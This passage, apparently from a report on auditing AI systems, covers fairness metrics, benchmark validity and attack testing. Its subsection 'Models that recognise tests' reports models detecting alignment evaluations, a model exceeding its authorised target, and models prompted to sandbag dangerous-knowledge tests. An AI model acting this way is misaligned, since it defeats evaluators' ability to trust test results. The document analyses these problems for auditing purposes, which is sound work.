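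Estimates of such costs vary widely. Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites research on tools that predict reoffending in which a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. If $k$ is this ratio and the predicted probabilities are calibrated, flagging everyone whose risk is above $1/(1+k)$ minimizes expected cost. That threshold is 28% at the low estimate and about 6% at the high one. Two courts that accept different estimates could therefore use very different thresholds, even if they agree on everything an auditor measured.

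Calibration does not depend on a threshold, but it is a weak requirement by itself. If 2% of applicants for the specialist post were qualified, a tool that gave every applicant a 2% chance of being qualified would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

### Three definitions of fairness between groups

Three definitions are central to the mathematical results:

- *Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, means that the tool selects the same share of each group. The impact ratio measures how far a tool departs from it.
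- *Equal error rates*, or equalised odds, means that the TPR and the FPR are the same for each group. Qualified people then have the same chance of selection whatever their group, and so do unqualified people.
- *Equal predictive value*, or predictive parity, means that the PPV is the same for each group, so a selection is equally good evidence that someone is qualified.

An auditor can check demographic parity, also called statistical parity, by counting how many people in each group applied and how many were selected. The other two definitions require knowing who was actually qualified. Bargh (2026) notes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted statistical parity, and that checking for equal error rates requires reliable information on true outcomes, which is not always available.

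Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified, perhaps because group B has had less access to training. The tool has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 160 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
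| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% |

An auditor who compares accuracy or error rates would find no difference between the groups, but the tool fails on demographic parity and equal predictive value. The PPV gap could also affect how recruiters behave. If they notice that half of the selected candidates from group B are unqualified, they have a reason to distrust all of them, including the 160 who are qualified.

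### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova published a formula that links these measures. In a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, there are $\text{TPR} \times pN$ true positives and $\text{FPR} \times (1-p)N$ false positives. PPV is the share of all positives that are true, so the ratio of false to true positives is

$$\frac{\text{FPR} \times (1-p)}{\text{TPR} \times p} = \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

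Rearranging gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and true positive rate but different base rates, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the tool makes no false positives.

To raise group B's PPV to 80% and keep its TPR at 80%, the developer would have to cut its FPR from 20% to 5%. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to be selected as one from group B. Demographic parity would require selecting 500 people from group B, the same number as from group A. But only 200 people in group B are qualified, so its PPV could not exceed 40%.

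Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about tools that give probabilities. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of qualified people is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of unqualified people. A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

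The main step takes a few lines of algebra. In a calibrated tool, a group's average score equals its base rate $p$. Let $a$ be the average score of qualified people and $b$ the average score of unqualified people, with the same values in both groups. Then

$$p = pa + (1-p)b, \quad \text{so} \quad p(1-a) = (1-p)b$$

Perfect prediction means $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which satisfies the equation for every $p$. Any other pair of values satisfies it for at most one $p$, so the two groups must then have the same base rate. The theorem applies to every method of scoring, including human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

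Later work measured the size of the trade-off. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, studied tools that predict a yes-or-no outcome and are calibrated for the population as a whole. For these tools, a weighted sum of the violations of the three conditions equals

$$\text{MSE} \times \left[P(A \mid \text{qualified}) - P(A \mid \text{unqualified})\right]$$

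MSE is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The bracket is group A's share of qualified people (71% in the example above) minus its share of unqualified people (38%). A developer who leaves the MSE unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, while halving the MSE halves the total. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many fairness interventions largely swapped one violation for another. But the total is not a safe audit score, because violations in opposite directions cancel out.

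Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the conflict between fairness conditions to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They proved that when base rates differ between two groups, a tool whose scores are informative but imperfect can satisfy at most one of these conditions across the groups: the same overall distribution of scores, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score.

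Matsui Smola and Smola also proved that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a tool as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, a tool that satisfies every criterion on the list will still violate some other criterion. The result is of limited importance to auditors because that criterion could concern a harmless difference, such as the average length of a CV. But it also means that a tool can pass a long list of fairness tests and still have a serious fault that none of them covers.

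### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica investigated its use in Broward County, Florida, where officials consulted the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated every score above "low", meaning 5 or more, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

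| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

ProPublica concentrated on error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave a medium or high score to nearly twice as large a share of black defendants as of white defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the vendor, Northpointe, "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It relied on predictive parity, meaning that defendants whom COMPAS labelled higher-risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

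Northpointe also objected that ProPublica should have counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that this cut-off made the disparity worse, since black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to have a high score as white defendants who did not reoffend. It added that Northpointe was discussing predictive values, while ProPublica had reported error rates.

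Both calculations were correct, and the formula shows why they are consistent. For black defendants, the three factors are 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, which multiply to an FPR of 45%. For white defendants, they are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52, which give 23%. If COMPAS had the same PPV and TPR for white defendants as for black defendants, the difference in base rates alone would still produce an FPR of 27% for white defendants and 45% for black defendants.

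Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the two-year datasets, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the formula holds for any set of counts, so a corrected table would show the same conflict if the base rates still differed.

A larger problem is that the records show arrests, not crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, such as drug use. Part of the gap in base rates may therefore reflect policing. If so, equal predictive value would mean only that COMPAS predicted arrests equally well for both groups.

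### Choosing one definition

The theorems show that no tool can satisfy every definition at once when base rates differ, but lawmakers or an industry can still choose one. A regulator could require that a hiring tool's TPR for women and men differ by no more than five percentage points, and specify the test data and procedure. Any competent auditor could check this. The tool might still have unequal predictive values, and the regulator would have to explain why it considered that acceptable.

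The best fairness measure depends on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, because a person the test misses never gets one. It suggests equal false positive rates for detention, because each false positive is someone held who would not have offended. It recommends calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. People can reasonably dispute these ethical arguments, but a standards body could use them to write different rules for different uses.

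Enforcing a choice is difficult in practice. An employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the people it rejected would have performed, so an auditor may have to pay a panel to review rejected applications.

Altering the test data can also hide a disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes research in which resampling hiring data to equalise base rates seemed to produce parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies. The paper also warns that reporting a single measure can obscure the trade-off. Auditors could avoid this by applying the pass level to one measure and publishing the others beside it.

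The law may also forbid the technical remedy for unequal error rates. A developer can often equalise them by setting a different threshold for each group, which means that women and men with the same score can get different decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that American constitutional law treats government decisions based explicitly on race or gender as suspect. An American regulator could therefore set a fairness target that a public agency had no lawful way of reaching.

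### Settling for approximate equality

Another response is to accept small gaps. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that would keep the gaps in all three within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, many combinations were possible when base rates differed by less than 20 points. More were possible when base rates were close to 50% and when PPV was high.

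In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, a five-point tolerance is not enough. If the developer improved both of group B's error rates by five points, the group's PPV would rise from 50% to only 59%, far below group A's 80%. With base rates of 51% and 39%, as in the COMPAS data, a more accurate tool could stay within the tolerance. A TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25% for the first group, with 80% and 20% for the second, would give PPVs of about 76% and 72%.

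Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets. They used an optimisation program to search for a set of people to select that would keep the gaps within limits without lowering PPV. For predictions of travel time in New York, it found such a set for some selection sizes, although base rates differed by up to 21 percentage points between racial groups. For a Ukrainian school exam it found none, although the rates for girls and boys were closer, at 4% and 11%. When an outcome is rare, a gap of a few percentage points can be a large proportional difference.

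The program had the true outcomes when it made its selections, so the experiment shows that fair selections exist, but not that a developer could train a model to find them. Approximate fairness is still a realistic basis for an audit criterion in some sectors. Someone would have to set the tolerance, and Bell and colleagues suggest that 2%, 5% or even 10% might be satisfactory, depending on the use.

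### Harms that group measures miss

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equal error rates are a poor goal. If two groups have different distributions of risk, a tool that estimates everyone's risk correctly will usually have different error rates for each group. Equalising those rates may require treating low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or high-risk members as low-risk. They prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. This depends on sound data, which is hard to get when the only available records are arrests.

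They also show how a calibrated score can discriminate. A bank could base its estimates on an applicant's neighbourhood and ignore income and credit history. If both racial groups defaulted at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the score would be calibrated for both and would pass an audit that tested only calibration. But the bank would be turning away creditworthy people, many of them from minorities, because of where they lived.

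Group averages also show little about how a tool treats any one person. An alternative, individual fairness, requires similar people to receive similar predictions. For the hiring tool, someone would have to decide which differences between CVs matter, and auditors could easily disagree.

The harm also depends on the decision's consequences. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk label leads to a longer sentence, the average extra penalty for one group's non-reoffenders equals the added sentence multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures and a label that added 12 months, black non-reoffenders would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white non-reoffenders. If the label led to help with housing instead, the same gap would give black non-reoffenders more help.

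Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, modelled how people might change their behaviour in response to the consequences of a tool's decisions. In their model, an institution first equalises error rates and then adjusts rewards or penalties until both groups have the same base rate. Equal error rates then no longer conflict with equal predictive value, but the same decision may carry a heavier penalty for one group than for the other. An auditor who sees only the tool's decisions could miss this unequal treatment. The result depends on people responding as the model assumes.

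### Fairness measures for generative models

All these measures assume a yes-or-no decision about a known population. But a general-purpose language model writes emails, summarises reports and answers questions for people all over the world. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definitions of fairness either do not extend to such a model or are unworkable in practice. There is no obvious population for which to equalise error rates. Removing gender from the input does not work either, because models can infer it from how a person writes. Two fair components can also form an unfair system when one feeds into the other.

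Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove this mathematically, so their claim of impossibility is weaker than the theorems about scores. They recommend evaluating models in specific contexts. If an employer uses a language model only to screen CVs, an auditor can again count selections and errors. The result would apply to that use and not to the model in general.

The results for free text also depend heavily on the prompts. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women. They used four types of prompt, with several wordings and occupations, and collected 3,200 responses. For each type, they measured how often stereotype keywords appeared in the responses about each group and recorded the highest rate.

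| Type of prompt | Highest rate for any group | Result with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% | Fail |
| Continue a story | 23% | Fail |
| List points about a workplace incident | 13% | Fail |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% | Pass |

An auditor who used only memos would pass the model, while one who used only stories would fail it for all four groups. Even with the same prompts, the highest rate varied by chance from 9.4% to 12.5% across repeated runs. Averaged over all the prompts, the groups looked almost identical. Counting keywords is a crude way to detect stereotypes, and the experiment tested a single small model, so the percentages are weak evidence about other systems. But the experiment shows that a 5% limit means little unless the standard also specifies the prompts.

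Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card", a standard form on which developers would disclose the prompts, groups, model settings, scoring method and treatment of refusals. Refusals matter because a model that declines to help one group more often than another treats that group worse, yet many audits discard those responses. A second auditor could use the card to repeat the test and see why two results differ. Developers could still choose prompts on which their models do well, and they would justify their own pass levels because the card sets no common ones.

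## Studies of whether benchmark scores measure what they claim

Even if a regulator settled on a measure of accuracy and a pass level, an audit could mislead because the test might not capture the quality in question. Researchers use a term from psychology, *construct validity*, for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A typing test has high construct validity as a measure of typing speed but low validity as a measure of how good a secretary someone would be. The applicant-screening tool's agreement with a panel of recruiters shows how well the tool imitates recruiters. It shows how well the tool finds good employees only if recruiters can recognise them from a CV.

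### Three reviews of benchmarks

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre collected about 100 papers from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Their review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), sorts the problems into nine categories.

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Data collection, annotation and documentation | Outsiders cannot find out who made the test data, when or how |
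| Weak construct validity | The test measures something other than the quality in its name |
| Social and cultural context | The test reflects its designers' assumptions and not its users' needs |
| Narrow diversity and scope | Most tests use text, often only in English, and run once |
| Commercial roots | Companies use scores as marketing and have little reason to look for faults |
| Rigging and gaming | Developers tune a model to the test or publish only flattering results |
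| Community vetting | A test becomes standard because many papers cite it |
| Rapid development and saturation | Models soon reach the top of the scale |
| Complexity and unknown unknowns | Testers cannot list every possible failure in advance |

One study compared what doctors said they wanted from AI with the clinical benchmarks then available. The tasks that doctors requested most urgently had no benchmark. An auditor of a medical product could therefore find many benchmarks but none that tests the task the product performs.

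Eriksson and colleagues chose papers to review by starting from well-known critiques and following the citations, and they left out most papers that introduce a new benchmark. Their review is a good catalogue of faults, but because of how they chose papers, it cannot show how common each fault is.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of how common such problems are. Its 29 reviewers screened the proceedings of leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, selected 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure and which tasks and metrics it used. Only about 16% of the articles used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether the top-scoring model was better or had scored higher by chance.

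Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations for benchmark designers. Designers should define the quality they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole of that quality. They should state the limits of any data they reuse and plan for questions leaking into training data. They should also compare models statistically, study the errors models make, and argue explicitly that the test is valid. An auditor could turn these recommendations into questions for a vendor, which would help expose a bad test, but the recommendations do not include a pass level.

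*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) had found the same weaknesses a year earlier, after scoring 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. Quality varied widely, and most neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate. According to Eriksson and colleagues, only four of the 24 came with scripts for replicating the results.

### Vague concepts and shortcuts

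A test cannot be valid without a stated purpose. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis that found four fairness benchmarks for language models left terms such as "stereotype" and "offensive language" undefined. Without definitions, people who label test sentences have to use their own, so the score depends partly on which labelers the designers hired.

"Alignment", roughly whether a model does what people intend, is similarly vague. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, on whose GDPx benchmark OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from tasks in which the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz still considers the model "pretty misaligned", because it is good at pleasing an AI grader and bad at working out what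 the user wanted. The score and his judgement could both be correct, since they concern different behaviour.

A well-defined test can also fail if the data contain a shortcut. In one study that Eriksson and colleagues describe, a model seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the positive images showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to detect the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed those images. It would have been least useful for patients who had not yet been diagnosed. A CV-screening tool could similarly learn to detect a reference number if an employer's software had stamped one on every shortlisted CV.

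Psychologists check whether tests measure what they claim by comparing them with each other. Tests of the same trait should rank people similarly (convergent validity), while tests of different traits should rank them differently (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

Some safety benchmarks do badly on the second check. Eriksson and colleagues cite research in which scores on several widely used safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and ETHICS, correlated strongly with models' general ability. A developer could present a general improvement in ability as progress on safety. The tests may still be useful, because a model that knows more may say fewer false things. But an auditor who relied on them could approve a capable but badly biased model.

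### Leaked questions, wrong answers and tuning

Language models are trained on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also published. If the training data includes the test questions, a model can reproduce the answers without being able to solve the problems. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check of GPT-4 on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved problems classified as easy that had appeared before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the easy problems added later.

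Few developers report on such leaks. Eriksson and colleagues cite an October 2024 count in which only 9 of 30 models came with information on the overlap between training and test data. A similar leak could affect the screening tool if the employer had once sent its 2,000 past applications to the vendor to help improve the product. Those applications would then no longer be a fair test.

Testing models on new questions can reduce the effect of memorization, but it makes scores harder to compare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on the nearly ten-year-old video game Slay the Spire. The models had learned a lot about the game in training, so the researchers also used its 2026 sequel (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the old game's hardest setting and 35% at the new game's. This suggests that memory did not explain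 all of its success, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two percentages do not show how much memory helped.

Wrong answer keys also distort scores. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge, contained an error. In the sample from the virology section, 57% did. Some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, and others were ambiguous or had no right option. If the key is wrong for 10 of 200 questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A score of 99% would be a reason to suspect that the model had memorised the key.

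A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing the questions. Eriksson and colleagues report that developers have optimised models for multiple-choice questions and that recipes for high scores circulate online. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare this to teaching a high-school student to the SAT, an American college entrance exam, which raises the student's score more than their knowledge. If a law named one benchmark as the test for market access, developers would have a much stronger reason to tune their models to it.

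### The margin of error

Suppose a system answers 170 of 200 questions correctly and so scores 85%. If the questions are a random sample of those it will meet in use, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 percentage points. The system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%. An auditor who had to decide whether it reached 82% could not say so with confidence. To reduce the margin to one point, the auditor would need about 4,900 questions.

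Comparisons between two systems are even less certain. If another system scores 80% on a different set of 200 questions, the margin of error for the difference is about 7.4 points, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. An auditor can reduce this margin by giving both systems the same questions. If only the first system is right on 14 of them, only the second is right on 4, and their results match on the rest, the gap is still five points but the margin falls to about 4.1, so the first system is probably better. This calculation requires the results for each question, which many developers do not publish.

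Some leaderboards now publish margins of error. *APEX Benchmarks*, the company Mercor's own tests of professional work, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% on one set of tasks, with margins of 4.7 and 4.9 points. The 2-point gap is smaller than either margin, so a buyer can't conclude from these scores that the model listed first is better.

These margins account only for chance in which questions were chosen. A language model can also give different answers to the same question on different days, and few of the benchmarks in *BetterBench* came with repeated runs. Leaked questions and wrong answer keys are more serious for an auditor because they bias the score in one direction, and adding more questions of the same kind does not remove that bias.

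### Saturation and the test setup

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 100% on the security test ExploitBench, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Frontier models had scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched six months earlier.

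Saturation matters less for an audit than for a ranking. A driving test is useful even though many drivers pass it, because its purpose is to stop the bad ones. But if every current product passes the benchmark named in a standard, the audit won't help a buyer choose between them. Committees that take years to write a standard may well pick a test that is obsolete by the time they publish.

The ARC-AGI-3 result also depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one. Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that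 earlier work stays available.

In November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. If the pass mark were 75%, the model would fail an audit that used the standard harness and pass one that used the adapted harness.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), reporting that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but customers can use these settings too, so the score with them enabled may be a better guide to the performance they will get.

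The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The harness gave the model a better memory but did not contain solutions to the games. Each score describes a model and a harness together, so a fair comparison between two developers requires deciding whether each may use its own harness.

Effort settings, which control how long a model works on a problem, also made a large difference with the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum, but with the adapted harness it scored at least 98% at every setting from medium up. An auditor who tests the applicant-screening tool at maximum effort may therefore learn little about how it performs in use if the vendor runs it at medium effort to save money.

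### Models that recognise tests

An audit assumes that the system behaves during the test as it will afterwards. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reported evidence against this assumption in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as intended, for example by staying within its assigned task.

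A model that behaves well while it suspects a test may behave well everywhere, or only when it thinks someone is checking. Its score is the same in both cases, and the finding does not show that suspicion changed its behaviour. Bad behaviour is still informative, since a model that breaks the rules while it suspects a test will probably break them at other times too.

An auditor might try to solve the problem by counting only the cases in which the model showed no suspicion. If the model showed suspicion in 96% of cases, a test of 500 would leave about 20. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour without suspicion could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Those 20 cases may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter or easier.

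OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a press report. This makes it harder to compare one generation with the next. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in a new evaluation, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Some of that improvement could come from the newer model being better at spotting the test.

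More realistic tests should help, because a model can recognize a test from inconsistent data or odd responses from a simulated tool. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, where the work is real, but an outside auditor usually has no access to that evidence.

Developers can also make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on harmless tests. A company might want this if a high score would bring stricter regulation. On ordinary accuracy tests, companies have an incentive to score well instead. A tool that sorts CVs is also less able to behave differently during a test if the test files look exactly like the ones it handles every day.

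### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI compared benchmark results with its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging about 65% of the points on Epoch's marking scheme, but no model reliably met the standard for Epoch's own work.

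Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none met the standard expected of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher.

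Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and another employer might set a lower standard. But Hong and colleagues give plausible reasons for the gap. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than models from people, and some developers train their models for the benchmarks. In October the models did best on well-defined work that suits benchmarks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting results.

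The choice of benchmarks also affects the ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. By 23 October, Epoch listed GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166 overall, probably because it had added results and recalculated the scale. The order had not changed, but if the pass level had been 168, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at first and passed a few weeks later.

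An older case shows the risk of relying on a developer's figures. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without sepsis. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63.

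At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, but only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis, so doctors would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Epic disputed the study. In 2022 it released a reworked model with a more standard definition of sepsis onset, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then found a likely reason for the original model's better scores. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture,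 a test for infection. The model had apparently picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as the X-ray model had picked up the chest drain.

### The case for benchmarks

One large advantage of benchmarks over the alternatives is that other people can repeat them. Two laboratories using the same questions, code and settings should get nearly the same score, whereas two employers grading Epoch's 11 tasks could reasonably disagree. Benchmarks are also cheap enough to run throughout a model's development, so developers can quickly notice when a change has made the model worse.

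Some faults, such as a wrong answer key, do little harm to comparisons because they lower every good model's score by about the same amount and may leave the order unchanged. Leaked questions do more harm, because they may be in one developer's training data but not in another's. Even the Epoch results give benchmarks some support, since the two models that led on real work in October were also close to the top of the index. The index seems to distinguish strong models from weak ones better than the strongest from each other.

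Better design can fix many of the other faults. Designers can define the concept they are measuring, have experts check the answers, publish margins of error and specify the test harness. They can also replace old questions or keep them secret, as the organisers of face recognition tests do. None of this requires new science, and Bean and colleagues' checklist covers most of it. Getting everyone to accept one definition of "fair" is harder, and no checklist can guarantee that a model won't detect that it is being tested.

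Epoch has begun to grade benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart reported its reviews of eight in October 2026. Epoch verified one, judged three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them was public. An auditor who wanted to judge a product with one of those four would have to investigate the benchmark first.

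## Attack experiments on robustness and security

The benchmarks described so far don't use questions designed to defeat a particular system. To learn how a system performs under worse conditions, an auditor has to change its inputs or attack it, and the result depends on which changes and attacks the auditor tries.

Ordinary changes can make an AI system fail without anyone intending it, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner, an employer starts recruiting in another country, or applicants make typing errors. An attacker instead searches for inputs that make the system fail. The security of the surrounding system is a separate matter, because a thief can copy the database of CVs, or a recruiter can secretly lower the cut-off score from 70 to 40 for a friend, without fooling the model.

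The average result is usually the relevant one when inputs vary in ordinary ways, but the worst result is what matters when someone is attacking the tool. Suppose an auditor makes ten versions of each of 100 weak CVs, with different fonts and layouts, and an applicant-screening tool wrongly passes exactly one version of each. The tool's accuracy is 90%, which may be good enough if applicants choose their layouts without thinking about the tool. If applicants can find the version that passes, its accuracy against them is zero.

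### Threat models

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Every attack test has one, even if the tester never writes it down.

Suppose one attack on the screening tool works once in 1,000 tries. Auditor A assumes that the attacker is a single applicant who submits one CV to get an interview. That attacker has a 0.1% chance, so A passes the tool. Auditor B assumes that the attacker is a company that writes CVs for clients, submits 1,000 of them, and learns which clients get interviews. That attacker will probably succeed at least once, so B fails the tool. Both auditors measured the tool correctly, but an employer who receives only the verdicts cannot tell why they differ.

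The result of an attack also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box* test the attacker can inspect the whole model, while in a *black-box* test the attacker sees only its outputs. A former employee could have a copy of a secret model, so a white-box test may be realistic even if the vendor considers it unfair.

Some testers express the threat model as a budget. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A regulator could set a minimum cost as the pass level, though the estimate would go out of date whenever someone found a cheaper attack.

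Public catalogues help auditors avoid overlooking types of attack. NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a database of attackers' techniques, and OWASP, a software security foundation, lists the ten main risks of applications built on language models. None of the three sets a pass level, so an auditor can report having tested for every item on OWASP's list even though there is no agreed limit on how many attacks may succeed.

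### Robust accuracy for image classifiers

Researchers have defined robustness to attack most precisely for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change up to a fixed size. For $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, a classifier $f$ and a maximum change $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

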